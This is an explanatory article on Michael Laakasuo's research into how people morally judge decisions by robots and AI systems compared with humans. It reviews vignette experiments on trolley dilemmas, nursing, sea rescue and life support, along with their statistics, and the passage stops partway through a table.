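# Michael Laakasuo on moral psychology and trust in AI decision-makers

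## Who Laakasuo is and what his experiments measure

Michael Laakasuo is a Finnish cognitive scientist who studies how people judge moral decisions that robots and AI systems make. He leads Moralities of Intelligent Machines, a research group that began at the University of Helsinki as an entry in a science competition. His earlier research dealt with poker, friendship, relations between groups and the evolutionary psychology of disgust, according to the Karel Čapek Center's short biography, *Michael Laakasuo*. The University of Turku's *Michael Laakasuo* lists him as a university lecturer in economic sociology, the post he held in 2025. He has also taken an associate professorship at the University of Southern Denmark. Jussi Palomäki and Marianna Drosinou have worked with him since the competition. More recent co-authors include Anton Kunnari and Mika Koverola in Helsinki, Kathryn Francis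 in Leeds, Robin Kopecký in Prague and Ivar Hannikainen in Granada.

The group started from practical puzzles, such as whom people hold responsible when a care robot gives a patient medicine and the patient dies: the robot, the person who handed it the drug, or the hospital that bought it. This example comes from *Moralities of Intelligent Machines*, the group's page in the Helsinki Challenge competition. Laakasuo wanted to found a new discipline for such questions, the moral psychology of robotics, before robots were making the decisions, as he explained in the University of Helsinki's *Do we demand higher moral standards of robots than we do of ourselves?* The discipline now exists, and *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) is a long review of its experiments. These experiments can establish what people find acceptable, but not whether people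 are right to find it so.

### How a vignette experiment works

Laakasuo's main tool is the vignette experiment, in which participants read a short story and rate what happens in it. For example, *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) uses a story set in 2051 about a man called Andy, who has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A doctor reviews his data, concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness, and either turns off his life support or keeps it on. The researchers wrote four versions, one for each combination of doctor (human or robot) and decision. Each participant reads only one version, picked at random.

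Random assignment allows a conclusion about causes. With enough people, the four groups will have much the same mix of ages, religious views and feelings about technology, so if the people who read about a robot give lower ratings, the robot is the likely reason. Reading only one version also keeps participants from working out that the comparison concerns machines. Knowing that might tempt them to be consistent or to make a point.

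This design requires a large sample. Laakasuo and his co-authors calculated that they needed 150 people per version, 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that explains 1% of the variation in ratings. An effect that small can be real even when nearly all the disagreement among participants comes from something other than the kind of doctor in the story.

After reading, participants rate how much they morally approve of the decision. In the life-support experiments, they rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was that the physician who carried out the decision did what was right, and another was that carrying out such a decision is morally wrong. The researchers reversed the scores on the second of these and two others before averaging, so that a high number always means approval. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), participants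 instead gave each decision a single rating from "very immoral" to "very moral", and Laakasuo averaged the ratings over several stories.

A rating of moral approval does not measure trust, which involves expecting a system to perform well and being ready to depend on it. Someone could believe that a robot doctor predicts recovery better than any human, want it consulted about a parent, and still think it wrong for a machine to end a life. The rating also doesn't measure willingness to use a system, since participants don't choose or risk anything and have to imagine the machine from a few lines of text. Laakasuo's current project adds virtual reality to the written stories so that people can watch the decision-maker at work. A lower rating for the machine doesn't necessarily mean disapproval. If a human's decision averages 5.5 and a machine's 4.5, participants approved of both, since the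 midpoint of the scale is 4. Nor does a gap between the two ratings show whether people are too hard on the machine or too easy on the human.

### A penalty on machines, or on one decision

Laakasuo's central finding is the human-robot moral judgment asymmetry. He and his colleagues define it as a difference in how people evaluate a robot's decision and a human's when the events before and after the decision are identical. They say the difference appears with only some moral problems.

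That restriction separates the asymmetry from algorithm aversion, which is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm or let it decide, whatever it decides. In Laakasuo's account, the asymmetry concerns the decisions rather than the decision-maker. He contrasts it with *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, in which Bigman and Gray (2018) found across nine studies that people do not want machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war, even when the outcome is good. Laakasuo replies that a general aversion should apply equally to everything a machine decides, and that in the experiments it does not.

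To illustrate the difference, suppose a parole officer, human or machine, either releases a prisoner or refuses to. The numbers below are made up.

| Average approval, 1 to 7 (invented numbers) | General penalty: release | General penalty: refuse | Penalty on one decision: release | Penalty on one decision: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human officer | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Machine officer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
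| Gap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the two decisions, the machine scores one point below the human in both halves of the table, so the two patterns can't be told apart from the average. Under the general penalty, the machine scores one point lower whichever decision it makes, but under the penalty on one decision, it scores two points lower for releasing the prisoner and the same as the human for refusing. The difference between the gaps, which statisticians call an interaction, is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 under the general penalty and 2.0 − 0.0 = 2.0 under the penalty on one decision. The asymmetry in Laakasuo's sense requires an interaction, so his experiments vary the decision as well as the decision-maker.

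Many experiments vary only the decision-maker, so their results cannot show whether people dislike robots in general or object only to a robot making a particular decision. Laakasuo and his co-authors raise this objection to a study by Stuart and Kneer, whose participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for unknowingly polluting groundwater when no harm followed. The study had no version in which the agent made a decision that did not pollute, so its result fits either explanation. The difference matters to designers, who can do little about a general dislike of machines by changing what a machine decides, whereas people who object to only one kind of decision might let a machine make the others without much protest.

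The gap between judgments of humans and machines can also favour the machine. Bonnefon and colleagues report that people judge a crash more severely when a self-driving car causes it than when a human driver does, but feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a person does. Laakasuo's formal definition of the gap covers both harsher and more lenient judgments of machines, but his summaries tend to mention only the harsher ones, probably because his own experiments mostly find those.

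The other complication is that the questionnaire separates judging a decision from judging a decision-maker less clearly than the theory does. A participant who must say whether "the robot physician" did what was right is rating an agent and an action at once. The interaction helps distinguish the two, since a general dislike of robots should lower both of the robot's scores, but it does not prove that participants judged them separately.

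### The origin of the effect in Malle's studies

Laakasuo traces the discovery of the asymmetry to Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, who adapted the trolley problem for robots with the roboticist Matthias Scheutz and others. In the usual version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Psychologists call diverting the trolley the utilitarian decision, because it gives the best overall outcome, and leaving it alone the deontological decision, because it follows a moral rule such as the rule against killing. The labels describe the choice, so a person can make the "utilitarian" choice without holding any utilitarian theory.

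Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, moved the story to a coal mine. Four miners are in a train that has lost its brakes, and a repairman, or an advanced repair robot, stands at a switch that could send the train towards a single miner instead. The team ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total and asked about permissibility, wrongness and blame. Scheutz and Malle later set out the main figures in Scheutz and Malle's *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*

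| Judgment in the 2015 study | Diverted the train | Did not divert it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who called the human's decision wrong | 49% | 15% |
| Participants who called the robot's decision wrong | 13% | 30% |
| Average blame for the human, 0 to 100 | 60 | 12 |
| Average blame for the robot, 0 to 100 | 40 | 29 |

The wrongness figures show an interaction in which the gap between robot and human changes sign. Far fewer people condemned the robot than the human for sacrificing one miner, but twice as many condemned it for doing nothing. A general penalty on machines cannot produce that pattern. In this story, people seem to have wanted the robot to choose the option that saved more lives.

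Blame followed a milder version of the pattern. The decision made a difference of 48 points for the human and 11 for the robot. In his 2023 paper, Laakasuo wrote that blame for the robot did not exceed blame for the human, but in his 2025 paper he wrote that Malle's participants tended overall to blame artificial agents more than humans. The figures above favour the 2023 wording, since a simple average over the two decisions gives 36 for the human and 34.5 for the robot.

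Scheutz and Malle soon found a limit to this result. They rewrote the mine story so that the single miner's death was the means of saving the others (the train slows down because it hits him), whereas the earlier story had treated it more as a side effect. Among 199 new participants, 36% called diverting the train wrong and 16% called not diverting it wrong, whether they were judging the man or the robot. Scheutz and Malle did not claim to know why. The original story was slightly ambiguous, so readers may have imagined the human as using the victim and the robot as merely causing a death. The new story also emphasized the lives saved more. When the same participants then judged the other agent, their answers depended on which agent they had judged first, which is a good reason to show each participant only one version.

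Other evidence from the same dilemma is mixed. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found the asymmetry again in three further studies. They called it the "Human-Robot (HR) asymmetry" years before Laakasuo wrote that the phenomenon had no proper name. Participants in these studies blamed robots more for inaction than for action, which had not been true of the 2015 blame scores. But *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, by Zhang and colleagues (2023), cites an experiment by Komatsu in which neither the kind of agent nor the choice affected judgments of wrongness.

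Malle's second scenario, a military one, comes from *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017), a conference paper that became a book chapter in 2019. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches a missile at a terrorist compound, endangering a child, or cancels the strike and risks a terrorist attack. For all three agents, more than 80% of the participants whose answers counted said the agent should launch. In Laakasuo's summary, however, people blamed the human pilot more for disobeying the order to strike than for following it, and blamed the AI about equally either way. Malle and colleagues suggest that people more readily see a pilot than a machine as part of a chain of command, which can justify what the pilot does.

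The drone studies have a weakness that bears on the whole method. Only 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and only 51% about the drone, and the reported comparisons rest on those respondents. Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people do not drop out for reasons connected with the version they read. Here the participants most inclined to think that a machine cannot be judged morally dropped out of the machine groups, while similar participants in the pilot group presumably stayed in. The drone result also rests on blame, which is directed at an agent, so the 2015 wrongness figures are a closer precedent for what Laakasuo measures.

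Researchers have since reported asymmetries in sea rescue, nursing and end-of-life care, but nobody can yet predict which decisions will produce one. Laakasuo calls this "still a scientific mystery" in a May 2025 press release, AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans*. He has €550,000 from the Research Council of Finland to study it from 2024 to 2028. The aim, according to Research.fi's *New Moralities of Intelligent Medical Technologies (NU-TECH)*, is a model that predicts from first principles when people will find a medical machine's decision less acceptable than a human's. He suspects that the human mind has no suitable intuitions for machines because it evolved without any to reason about. Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to machines seeming to lack a complete mind. Why do people judge machines differently, and should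 that affect where AI is used?

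## Why people might judge machines differently

If Laakasuo's evolutionary explanation is right, the lower ratings rest partly on a mistake about what machines are. Bigman and Gray instead attribute the ratings to machines' lack of minds, which would mean that people are holding machines to a standard they would also apply to a human.

### Borrowed categories

*Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse* (Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest statement of the account. It starts from folk theories, the untaught expectations people use to predict the world around them. Folk psychology explains what people and animals do by what they want, feel and believe. Folk biology covers how living things grow and reproduce, and folk physics covers how objects move. To apply the right theory, people first have to sort what they meet into categories such as predator,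 pet, plant and tool, each of which brings its own automatic inferences. For example, someone who takes a shape in the grass for a predator starts guessing what it wants, but people don't do this with a hammer. The most basic division is between agents and everything else, and children can make it at a very early age.

Robots and AI systems belong on both sides of that division because they are manufactured, like hammers, but pursue goals, like animals. The human mind evolved before such machines existed, so it has no evolved category for them. The psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues had already proposed that they form a "new ontological category", and Laakasuo's group adopted the term. The group uses "ontological" to refer to the mind's built-in habits of sorting things, not to a philosopher's list of what exists. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2021) argue in *Moral psychology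 and artificial agents (part one)* that this category fundamentally confounds human moral cognition.

People have no separate category for machines, so they put them in an existing one, based largely on appearance. Many people feel sorry for a robot dog when someone kicks it and think badly of the person who did it, but few think it is cruel to bang on a keyboard. Care home residents stroke their care robots and tell them stories.

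The errors depend on which category people borrow. If they treat a machine as a person, they anthropomorphize it, attributing feelings, intentions or a personality to it. They infer a conscious being because goal-directed behaviour normally comes from one. If they treat the machine as a tool, they conclude that it only does what its programmers told it to do. Laakasuo and his co-authors accept that this is literally true but say it wrongly suggests that the programmers can always predict what the machine will do. In 2013, for example, DeepMind gave a learning program only the changing pixels of Atari games and the aim of a high score. The program worked out how to play by itself and beat the best human players at some games. Laakasuo's group also attributes some people's excessive trust in algorithms to borrowed categories.

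This is a plausible description of how people talk about robots. But the 2021 review builds its argument from other people's findings, and one step is weak. It claims that people can't be expected to understand AI or its ethical problems without extensive education, because AI runs on logic and probability and people are bad at both. People don't understand neurons either, yet they judge each other's decisions all the time. If the account is right, people lack a reliable shortcut for judging machines like the one they have for judging each other, which is a separate matter from knowing how the machines work.

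The group also saw some merit in the rival theory. In *Moral psychology and artificial agents (part two)*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2021) reviewed the experiments available by then. They concluded that people treat robots similarly to humans, but not identically, and that the way people perceive minds explains some of the oddities.

### The moral uncanny valley

The idea of borrowed categories leads to a more definite prediction about robots that look almost human. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, until the robots look nearly but not quite human and people find them eerie. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. Researchers still disagree about its cause. In *Moral Uncanny Valley*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021) favour the category-competition hypothesis, which attributes the eeriness to ambiguity rather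 than to human likeness itself. When an object could be one of two things, it prompts two competing interpretations, and the mental effort of sorting them out feels unpleasant. The researchers predicted that this unpleasantness would also affect how people judged the object's decisions.

They first tested this with 150 people at a public library in Espoo, Finland. Each participant saw a picture of one decision-maker beside three dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The picture showed a man, Honda's robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or "iClooney", a blend of Sonny with a human face. They included Asimo to rule out the simpler explanation that people rate any nonhuman decision-maker lower. If that were true, Asimo should lose approval along with the two eerie robots.

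In the planned comparison of the man and Asimo with Sonny and iClooney, people judged the eerie pair's decisions as less moral (p = 0.02, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2 times in 100). The broader tests found no significant difference among the four agents or between the two kinds of decision. A planned comparison can detect a difference that a broad test misses because it tests a narrower hypothesis. Still, each version had only about 19 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the contrast ran from 0.22 to 2.51, so the data are much better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

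The researchers therefore repeated the experiment online with 398 people and a fourth dilemma. The same contrast appeared (p = 0.003), with a narrower interval of 0.26 to 1.36. Participants also rated refusing to sacrifice anyone as more moral than sacrificing someone, regardless of who made the decision.

In the University of Helsinki's *The appearance of robots affects our perception of the morality of their decisions*, Laakasuo took these results to mean that people do not find it strange for a robot to make a moral decision, since they accepted Asimo's decisions as readily as the man's. That is evidence against a general aversion to machines, and it is also hard to reconcile with the new ontological category explanation. Asimo belongs to that category as much as iClooney does, so if lacking a category for robots were enough to distort moral judgment, Asimo's ratings should have been lower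 too. Category competition explains the result better, and it would apply equally well to an ambiguous object that had existed for a million years.

The 2021 result is a general penalty for one kind of robot, not an asymmetry in Laakasuo's own sense. In the larger study, the eerie robots lost approval whether they sacrificed someone or refused to, and there was no sign that the penalty depended on the decision (p = 0.64 for the interaction).

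In a 2023 follow-up, Laakasuo showed 624 people full-body photographs of four real robots and a man. Participants rated how creepy, moral and mentally capable the figure seemed, then judged its decisions in a series of dilemmas. This time the effect of the agent's appearance depended on its decision. When the agent sacrificed someone, participants rated the two creepiest robots lower than the man and a pleasant-looking robot (p = 0.04). When the agent refused, the pattern reversed and the creepy robots got the highest ratings (p = 0.02). Laakasuo had not predicted the second result, and he wrote that nobody had reported it before.

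One of the two creepy robots was a very lifelike android, as the theory requires. The other looked very mechanical, and it contributed more to the effect than the android did. This doesn't fit Mori's valley, because his curve plots unease against human likeness, and an obviously mechanical robot should come before the dip. The results form a valley only if the robots are ordered by how uneasy they make people feel, and then the finding is just that people approve less of sacrifices made by robots they find creepy.

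Laakasuo tested whether creepiness or perceived mind explained the dip. Adjusting for creepiness made the dip statistically insignificant, while adjusting for perceived mind barely changed it, so he concluded that mind perception was not driving the effect. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. The estimated dip shrank from 1.08 to 0.74 after adjusting for creepiness and to 0.99 after adjusting for perceived mind, a modest difference given how uncertain all three estimates are. He also averaged 17 questions about pain, feeling, agency and consciousness into a single score, which could hide the effects of one kind of mental capacity. Finally, adjusting for creepiness did not explain why creepy robots earned extra approval for refusing.

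Laakasuo suggests that people judge a robot's decision against what they expected of it beforehand. Only the lifelike android met expectations when it sacrificed someone, while the man disappointed people most. But before any decision was made, participants had rated the android as the least moral of the five figures and the man as the most moral, so the man's rating had more room to drop.

A second experiment in the 2023 paper, with 221 library visitors in Espoo, found no effect. It used computer-made images, including two blends of human and robot. Laakasuo's explanation is that these images had not produced the uncanny valley in earlier tests, so there was no unease to affect how people judged the decisions. That is reasonable, but it's a problem for category competition, since a half-human, half-robot face is highly ambiguous. The sample was too small to settle the matter, as the confidence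 interval, from −0.53 to 0.82, just includes the effect found online in 2021.

### Whether people object to a missing mind

Psychologists who study mind perception usually distinguish agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel. Bigman and Gray argue that people want both in anyone who makes moral decisions, and that machines seem to have little agency and almost no capacity to feel. In *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, participants rated the extent to which a human or a computer should make a given moral decision.

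| Decision | Human, 1 to 5 | Computer, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Missile strike, successful and failed versions together | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the gap in acceptance, and in both surgery studies no significant gap remained after the researchers controlled for them. This kind of analysis can't establish a cause, though. Humans and computers differ so much in perceived mind that the ratings add little information beyond which of the two a participant had read about.

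A better test is to vary the decision-maker's mental capacities while keeping the decision-maker human. Bigman and Gray described a human officer, Colonel Jones, as high or low in agency and in experience. People thought it more acceptable for him to order a drone strike when he had high rather than low agency (3.27 against 2.71) and high rather than low experience (3.24 against 2.76). So a lack of mind counts against a human decision-maker too, and explaining that doesn't require a theory about robots. I would count this as the best evidence for their view if it concerned machines.

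The same approach was less effective with a machine. A computer that spoke with feeling and described its own emotions was rated higher for experience than a flat-voiced version (1.95 against 1.14), but people were not significantly more willing to let it decide about the surgery (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suspect that an emotional computer is unnerving, which would cancel the benefit. The manipulation was also weak, since 1.95 out of 5 is still a low rating for experience. Agency may also matter more than experience. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that people judge machines more like humans when they see more agency in them, but not when they see more experience.

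People don't always require a decision-maker to seem to have a mind. When a doctor and a computer were each right 75% of the time, only 7% of participants chose the computer, but 72% chose it when its success rate was 95%.

Whether machines seem mindless depends on what researchers ask. In the groundwater experiment from Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), 513 people read about a human employee, a company or a robot using a polluting fertilizer. Participants were as willing to say the robot knew about the pollution as to say the human did. They could choose a more cautious phrase, such as "had information", but didn't prefer it for the robot. How wrong the action seemed depended heavily on whether the agent knew, and hardly at all on the kind of agent. Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human, especially when people fell ill. Stuart and Kneer favour the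 explanation that when real harm occurs, people look for a human to hold responsible instead of the robot.

This result partly supports the mind theory, because people judged the wrongness to be roughly equal where they saw equal knowledge. But knowing about pollution requires a much less developed mind than feeling sorry about it, and Stuart and Kneer did not ask about feelings.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans to rate 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human, on scales from 0 to 100. The AI systems scored between 22 and 39 for agency and between 5 and 17 for experience, and ChatGPT's score for experience was not significantly different from a rock's. Their scores for moral agency, which combined how wrong it would be for the system to harm someone with how responsible it would be for a bad outcome,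 were higher. They ranged from 23 for a Roomba vacuum cleaner to 55 for a self-driving Tesla, which was close to a chimpanzee's score.

People generally attributed more moral agency to the AI systems they thought had more of a mind, as Bigman and Gray would expect. But Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, ranked first for agency and fairly low for moral agency. Perhaps people hold a self-driving car to moral standards because it can kill someone, whatever they think of its mind.

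Laakasuo argues against the mind theory, as he does against any explanation based on a general aversion, that the effect should be the same for every decision. Besides Malle's studies, he cites a sea-rescue experiment by Jukka Sundvall and colleagues. Participants accepted either choice from a human lifeguard but disapproved when a robot saved two drunk people who had caused the accident instead of one innocent victim, even though the robot presumably had the same mind whichever choice it made.

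The objection defeats the simplest version of the mind theory, but not a version in which some decisions require more thought and feeling than others. People might think that abandoning an innocent victim takes compassion and judgment, while rescuing that victim only takes following a rule. Then a mindless machine would lose approval for the first decision and not the second. To test this, researchers would have to ask one group how much thought and feeling each decision requires, and see whether the answers predict another group's ratings of the machine.

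Bigman and Gray's experiments can't settle the matter. The two researchers varied whether the surgery or missile strike succeeded, but the computer always chose to operate or fire. They also asked whether the computer should be making the decision, whereas Laakasuo asks whether the decision was right. Both findings could be true, because someone can consistently believe that a computer shouldn't have made the decision about a child's surgery and that it decided correctly.

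### Whether evolution predicts which decisions suffer

Laakasuo's objection also applies to his own theory. If people judge robots oddly because no category for robots evolved, that explanation applies to every decision a robot makes. To explain a penalty on one decision, the theory would have to specify which category people borrow in a given story and what that category implies about each choice. It does neither, so it could fit either result. If people condemn the rescue robot for choosing the drunk pair, they may be treating it as a tool that ought to follow rules, and if they had excused it, they might have been treating it as a person.

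In Malle's mine story, people were more tolerant of a robot than of a human for sacrificing one person, and less tolerant of it for doing nothing. The 2023 study found the reverse for creepy robots, which lost approval for sacrificing someone and gained it for refusing. Laakasuo attributes the reversal to the dilemmas, since his involve the decision-maker personally in the killing, while Malle's robot only has to throw a switch. He cites Zhang, Chen and Xu, who found that people expect robots to be more utilitarian in such personal dilemmas. But it is not clear why people would disapprove of a robot for making a sacrifice they expected.

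The evolutionary part of the theory is also hard to separate from a simpler explanation, that AI is unfamiliar. People who had learned all their categories from experience would be just as puzzled by a new kind of thing. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the difficulty should fade as people get used to AI, and people who work with robots should have less of it. If the cause is evolved categories, the difficulty should last longer, though Laakasuo's group allows that education and culture could eventually supply the missing category. None of the appearance experiments compared people with more and less experience of robots, a comparison Laakasuo recommends for future studies.

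In their 2025 paper on life support, Laakasuo and colleagues report that the difference in how people judged humans and machines depended on how automated the decision was and on the patient's autonomy. They concede that existing theories predict neither of these patterns. They traced part of the difference to doubts about the machine's competence and its ability to explain itself, which people could also have about a human doctor.

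## Medical decisions by humans and machines

### The patient who refuses medicine

Laakasuo's nursing story is set in 2035. A patient in compulsory treatment refuses to take their medicine, and the chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must have it. The nurse, either a woman called Lena or a robot called Lena-X, knows that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse then either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the order. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues read the story to 30 care home residents and then used it in four experiments with 2,150 participants.

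The residents were 80 years old on average and heard only the version in which the robot uses force. Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over their own treatment. Many became so absorbed in this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Some thought a human nurse would have been worse, because she would know what she was doing to the patient, but many others pointed out that a patient could at least ask a human for her reasons.

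Participants rated the nurse's actions from 1 to 7 on ten statements, such as whether the actions were necessary, morally right or inhumane. In the first experiment, ratings of the human and robot nurses differed greatly when the nurse used force, but not significantly when the nurse left the patient unmedicated. The other three experiments each added one detail to the story to see whether the difference would go away.

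| Detail added to the story | Participants | Human's lead when forcing the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 0.97 |
| Colleagues praise the nurse's work | 981, with the next row | 0.58 |
| The nurse makes constant mistakes | | 0.68 |
| The patient is unchanged the next day | 267, with the next row | 0.56 |
| The patient dies of a sudden illness the next day | | 0.70 |
| A human or an AI doctor gave the order | 500 | about 0.7 |

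The last figure is an estimate. The paper gives 1.44, but the test statistics suggest this is the sum of two gaps, one for each kind of doctor.

The University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?* describes the result as people trusting human nurses but not robots. The published result is about approval, however. The researchers also asked about trust but left those answers for another paper.

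The gap between the robot's ratings and the human nurse's hardly changed when colleagues praised the robot's work, so an assumption that the robot was bad at its job does not explain the gap. People preferred a competent human nurse to disobey the order, but they preferred an error-prone one to obey it, by 0.35 points. The robot's ratings showed no such reversal. A version about likeable and unlikeable nurses gave a similar result, though the unlikeable robot's main fault was a poor battery rather than a moral failing.

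Force was no less acceptable when the whole chain of command was automated than when only the nurse was a robot. Participants approved of disobedience most when a robot nurse refused an AI doctor's order. A weakness of the design is that the nurse can respect the patient's wishes only by disobeying, so participants may dislike robots that override patients, or they may like robots that question orders. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) gave the second explanation after an early draft of the paper appeared. The first fits most of the data better, because people usually rated humans and robots about the same for disobeying, but there were exceptions. For example, people were more lenient towards an error-prone robot that disobeyed than towards an error-prone human who did.

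The wording could matter too. Lena "decides" what to do, while the robot "calculates" that it is better to use force, which sounds colder.

In *Ethics 4.0*, an independent team (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of the story without force. They asked 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, about a human or robot that either accepted the patient's refusal or did not. Participants again preferred the one that accepted it. The human scored higher than the robot on responsibility and warmth, but the team does not report a difference in moral acceptance. Perhaps people mind a robot using force on a patient much more than a robot disagreeing with the patient.

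### Expecting more of a rescue robot

A machine might also lose approval because people hold it to a higher standard. If people expect a robot to get hard decisions right, they give it no credit for a good choice and condemn it more for a bad one. The best evidence comes from the sea-rescue experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), in which a lifeguard has time to save either one fisherman or two motorboaters.

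In the first experiment, 216 participants approved of the robot 1.01 points more when it saved the innocent fisherman than when it saved the two drunk motorboaters who had caused the crash. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 and not significant. When the story had only one motorboater, so that the victims differed in blame but not in number, whether the lifeguard was a human or a robot no longer made a significant difference.

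Later experiments varied which boat had the drunk driver. The robot did worst when it saved one drunk fisherman and left two innocent people in the water, a choice that saved fewer people and favored the one at fault. Participants rated this decision as less acceptable from the robot than from the human, by 0.69 points in an English-speaking sample and 0.76 in a Czech one. When the robot saved two drunk motorboaters instead, the gaps were 0.06 and 0.40.

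These results support the idea of higher standards, and so do the nursing results, since people generally approved less of forcing the medicine. But the gap of 0.06 is hard to reconcile with the original finding, because saving the two drunk motorboaters was the choice that had lowered approval of the robot in the first experiment. The results may differ because the later experiments used different questions and had each person judge both outcomes.

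### Switching off life support

In eight life-support experiments with 5,837 participants, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people approved less of the more popular decision when a robot made it than when a human did. Study 1a used the story about Andy, the man in a coma, and 628 people passed its checks. They approved of switching off his life support 0.76 points less when a robot doctor made the decision than when a human did (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.04). Approval of keeping it on did not differ significantly.

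Averaged over both doctors, participants approved of switching off 0.48 points more than of keeping on. Together, these figures imply that they preferred switching off by about 0.86 points when the human decided and by about 0.10 when the robot did. So they gave the human doctor extra approval for switching off but gave the robot almost none. They didn't think the robot had made the worse choice. A theory that people condemn machines especially for bad choices doesn't predict this pattern.

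Study 1b repeated the experiment with 301 Czech speakers, including some science fiction fans. The gap for switching off was 0.52 (0.14 to 0.90), and the gap for keeping on was again not significant. Because the results were similar in both samples, the effect probably does not depend on English wording.

The next three studies separated recommending a decision from making it. In Studies 2a and 2b, life support was always switched off, and the two roles went to two humans, to an AI and a human doctor, or to an AI and a robot doctor. The all-human team scored higher than the all-machine team, by 0.81 points among 285 Finnish speakers and by 1.04 among 401 English speakers. The mixed team scored in between, about 0.3 points below the all-human team in the Finnish sample and 0.5 in the English one, based on the reported differences, even though a human doctor had reviewed the AI's recommendation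 and made the final decision.

Study 3 added a team in which a human made the recommendation and a robot made the decision, and asked each of 1,154 people to judge both endings. Approval of switching off was 0.63 points lower for the all-machine team than for the all-human team, while approval of keeping on stayed flat. The evidence for this apparent replication is stronger for the recommender, whose effect clearly depended on the decision (p = 0.001), than for the decider, whose effect only just did (p = 0.049). The analysis also seems to have treated each person's two ratings as independent. They probably aren't, since someone who approves of switching off may well disapprove of keeping on, and allowing for that would weaken the result for the decider further.

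### Doubts about the machine's competence

Caution may explain the pattern in Study 1a. Switching off life support is irreversible and Andy might have woken up, whereas a doctor who keeps him alive can reconsider. If people trust a robot's prognosis less than a human's, they have more reason to want the robot to be cautious. Laakasuo and colleagues credit this explanation to an anonymous reviewer. It depends on people seeing the robot as less competent, so Study 5 tested the role of competence by describing the doctor as either precise and praised by colleagues or error-prone and not up to the job. The 1,089 participants judged both decisions.

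When both doctors were described as competent, the robot's penalty for switching off life support shrank to 0.15 points and was no longer significant, as the caution theory predicts. But a penalty of 0.47 points appeared for keeping it on. Caution can't explain this, because keeping the patient alive is the safe option. People may instead have held the robot to a higher standard, thinking that a machine competent enough to know that Andy wouldn't wake should have switched off his life support.

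Competence affected approval of both doctors, but it explains less of the difference between them. The nursing experiments suggest the same, since a gap of 0.58 remained between a competent human and a competent robot.

Study 6 examined explanations, which many of the care home residents had wanted from a nurse. All 1,097 participants read about a competent AI that switched off a patient's life support. For half, the AI used a method it could explain, such as a decision tree, and gave a brief explanation. For the others, it used a method such as a deep neural network and told them why its predictions were hard to explain. The researchers also randomly varied the AI's past accuracy between 77% and 97%.

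Participants noticed the difference in explainability, rating the explainable methods 79 out of 100 and the others 48. Yet the explainable AI gained only 0.21 points of approval, and explainability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The researchers estimate that 12 more percentage points of accuracy would make up for the lack of an explanation. Accuracy and explainability both affected approval, but only slightly.

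Study 6 also had no human doctor, so it can't show whether explanations narrow the gap between humans and machines, since people might want an explanation just as much from a human. Explaining how a decision tree works is also different from what the residents described, which was being able to ask a nurse why she was doing this to them.

### Whether the patient's wishes make the difference

Laakasuo and colleagues give most weight to autonomy, the patient's right to decide. On this view, people sometimes accept a human overriding a patient's decision, but not a machine. The nursing experiments fit this view well because the patient has refused. Andy's case is harder because nobody knows what he wants, so either switching off his life support or keeping it on might violate his wishes.

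The patient in Study 4 can speak. He is terminally ill, can't breathe properly, and repeatedly asks a human or robot doctor for help. The doctor withholds a respirator, withdraws one, gives pain relief that turns out to be fatal, or sedates him so that he dies. Since he has asked for this, a robot that agrees isn't overriding him, and the gap should disappear.

The researchers write in their abstract that the gap in approval between robot and human decisions disappeared for active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator at the patient's request. The results support this only for removing the respirator, and only weakly. The 830 participants approved of the robot's decisions 0.43 points less on average (0.24 to 0.62) than of the human's. The gap was significant for three of the four treatments, including the sedation intended to cause death.

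| Situation in the 2025 paper | Decision | Human's lead over the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Comatose patient, Study 1a | Switch off | 0.76 |
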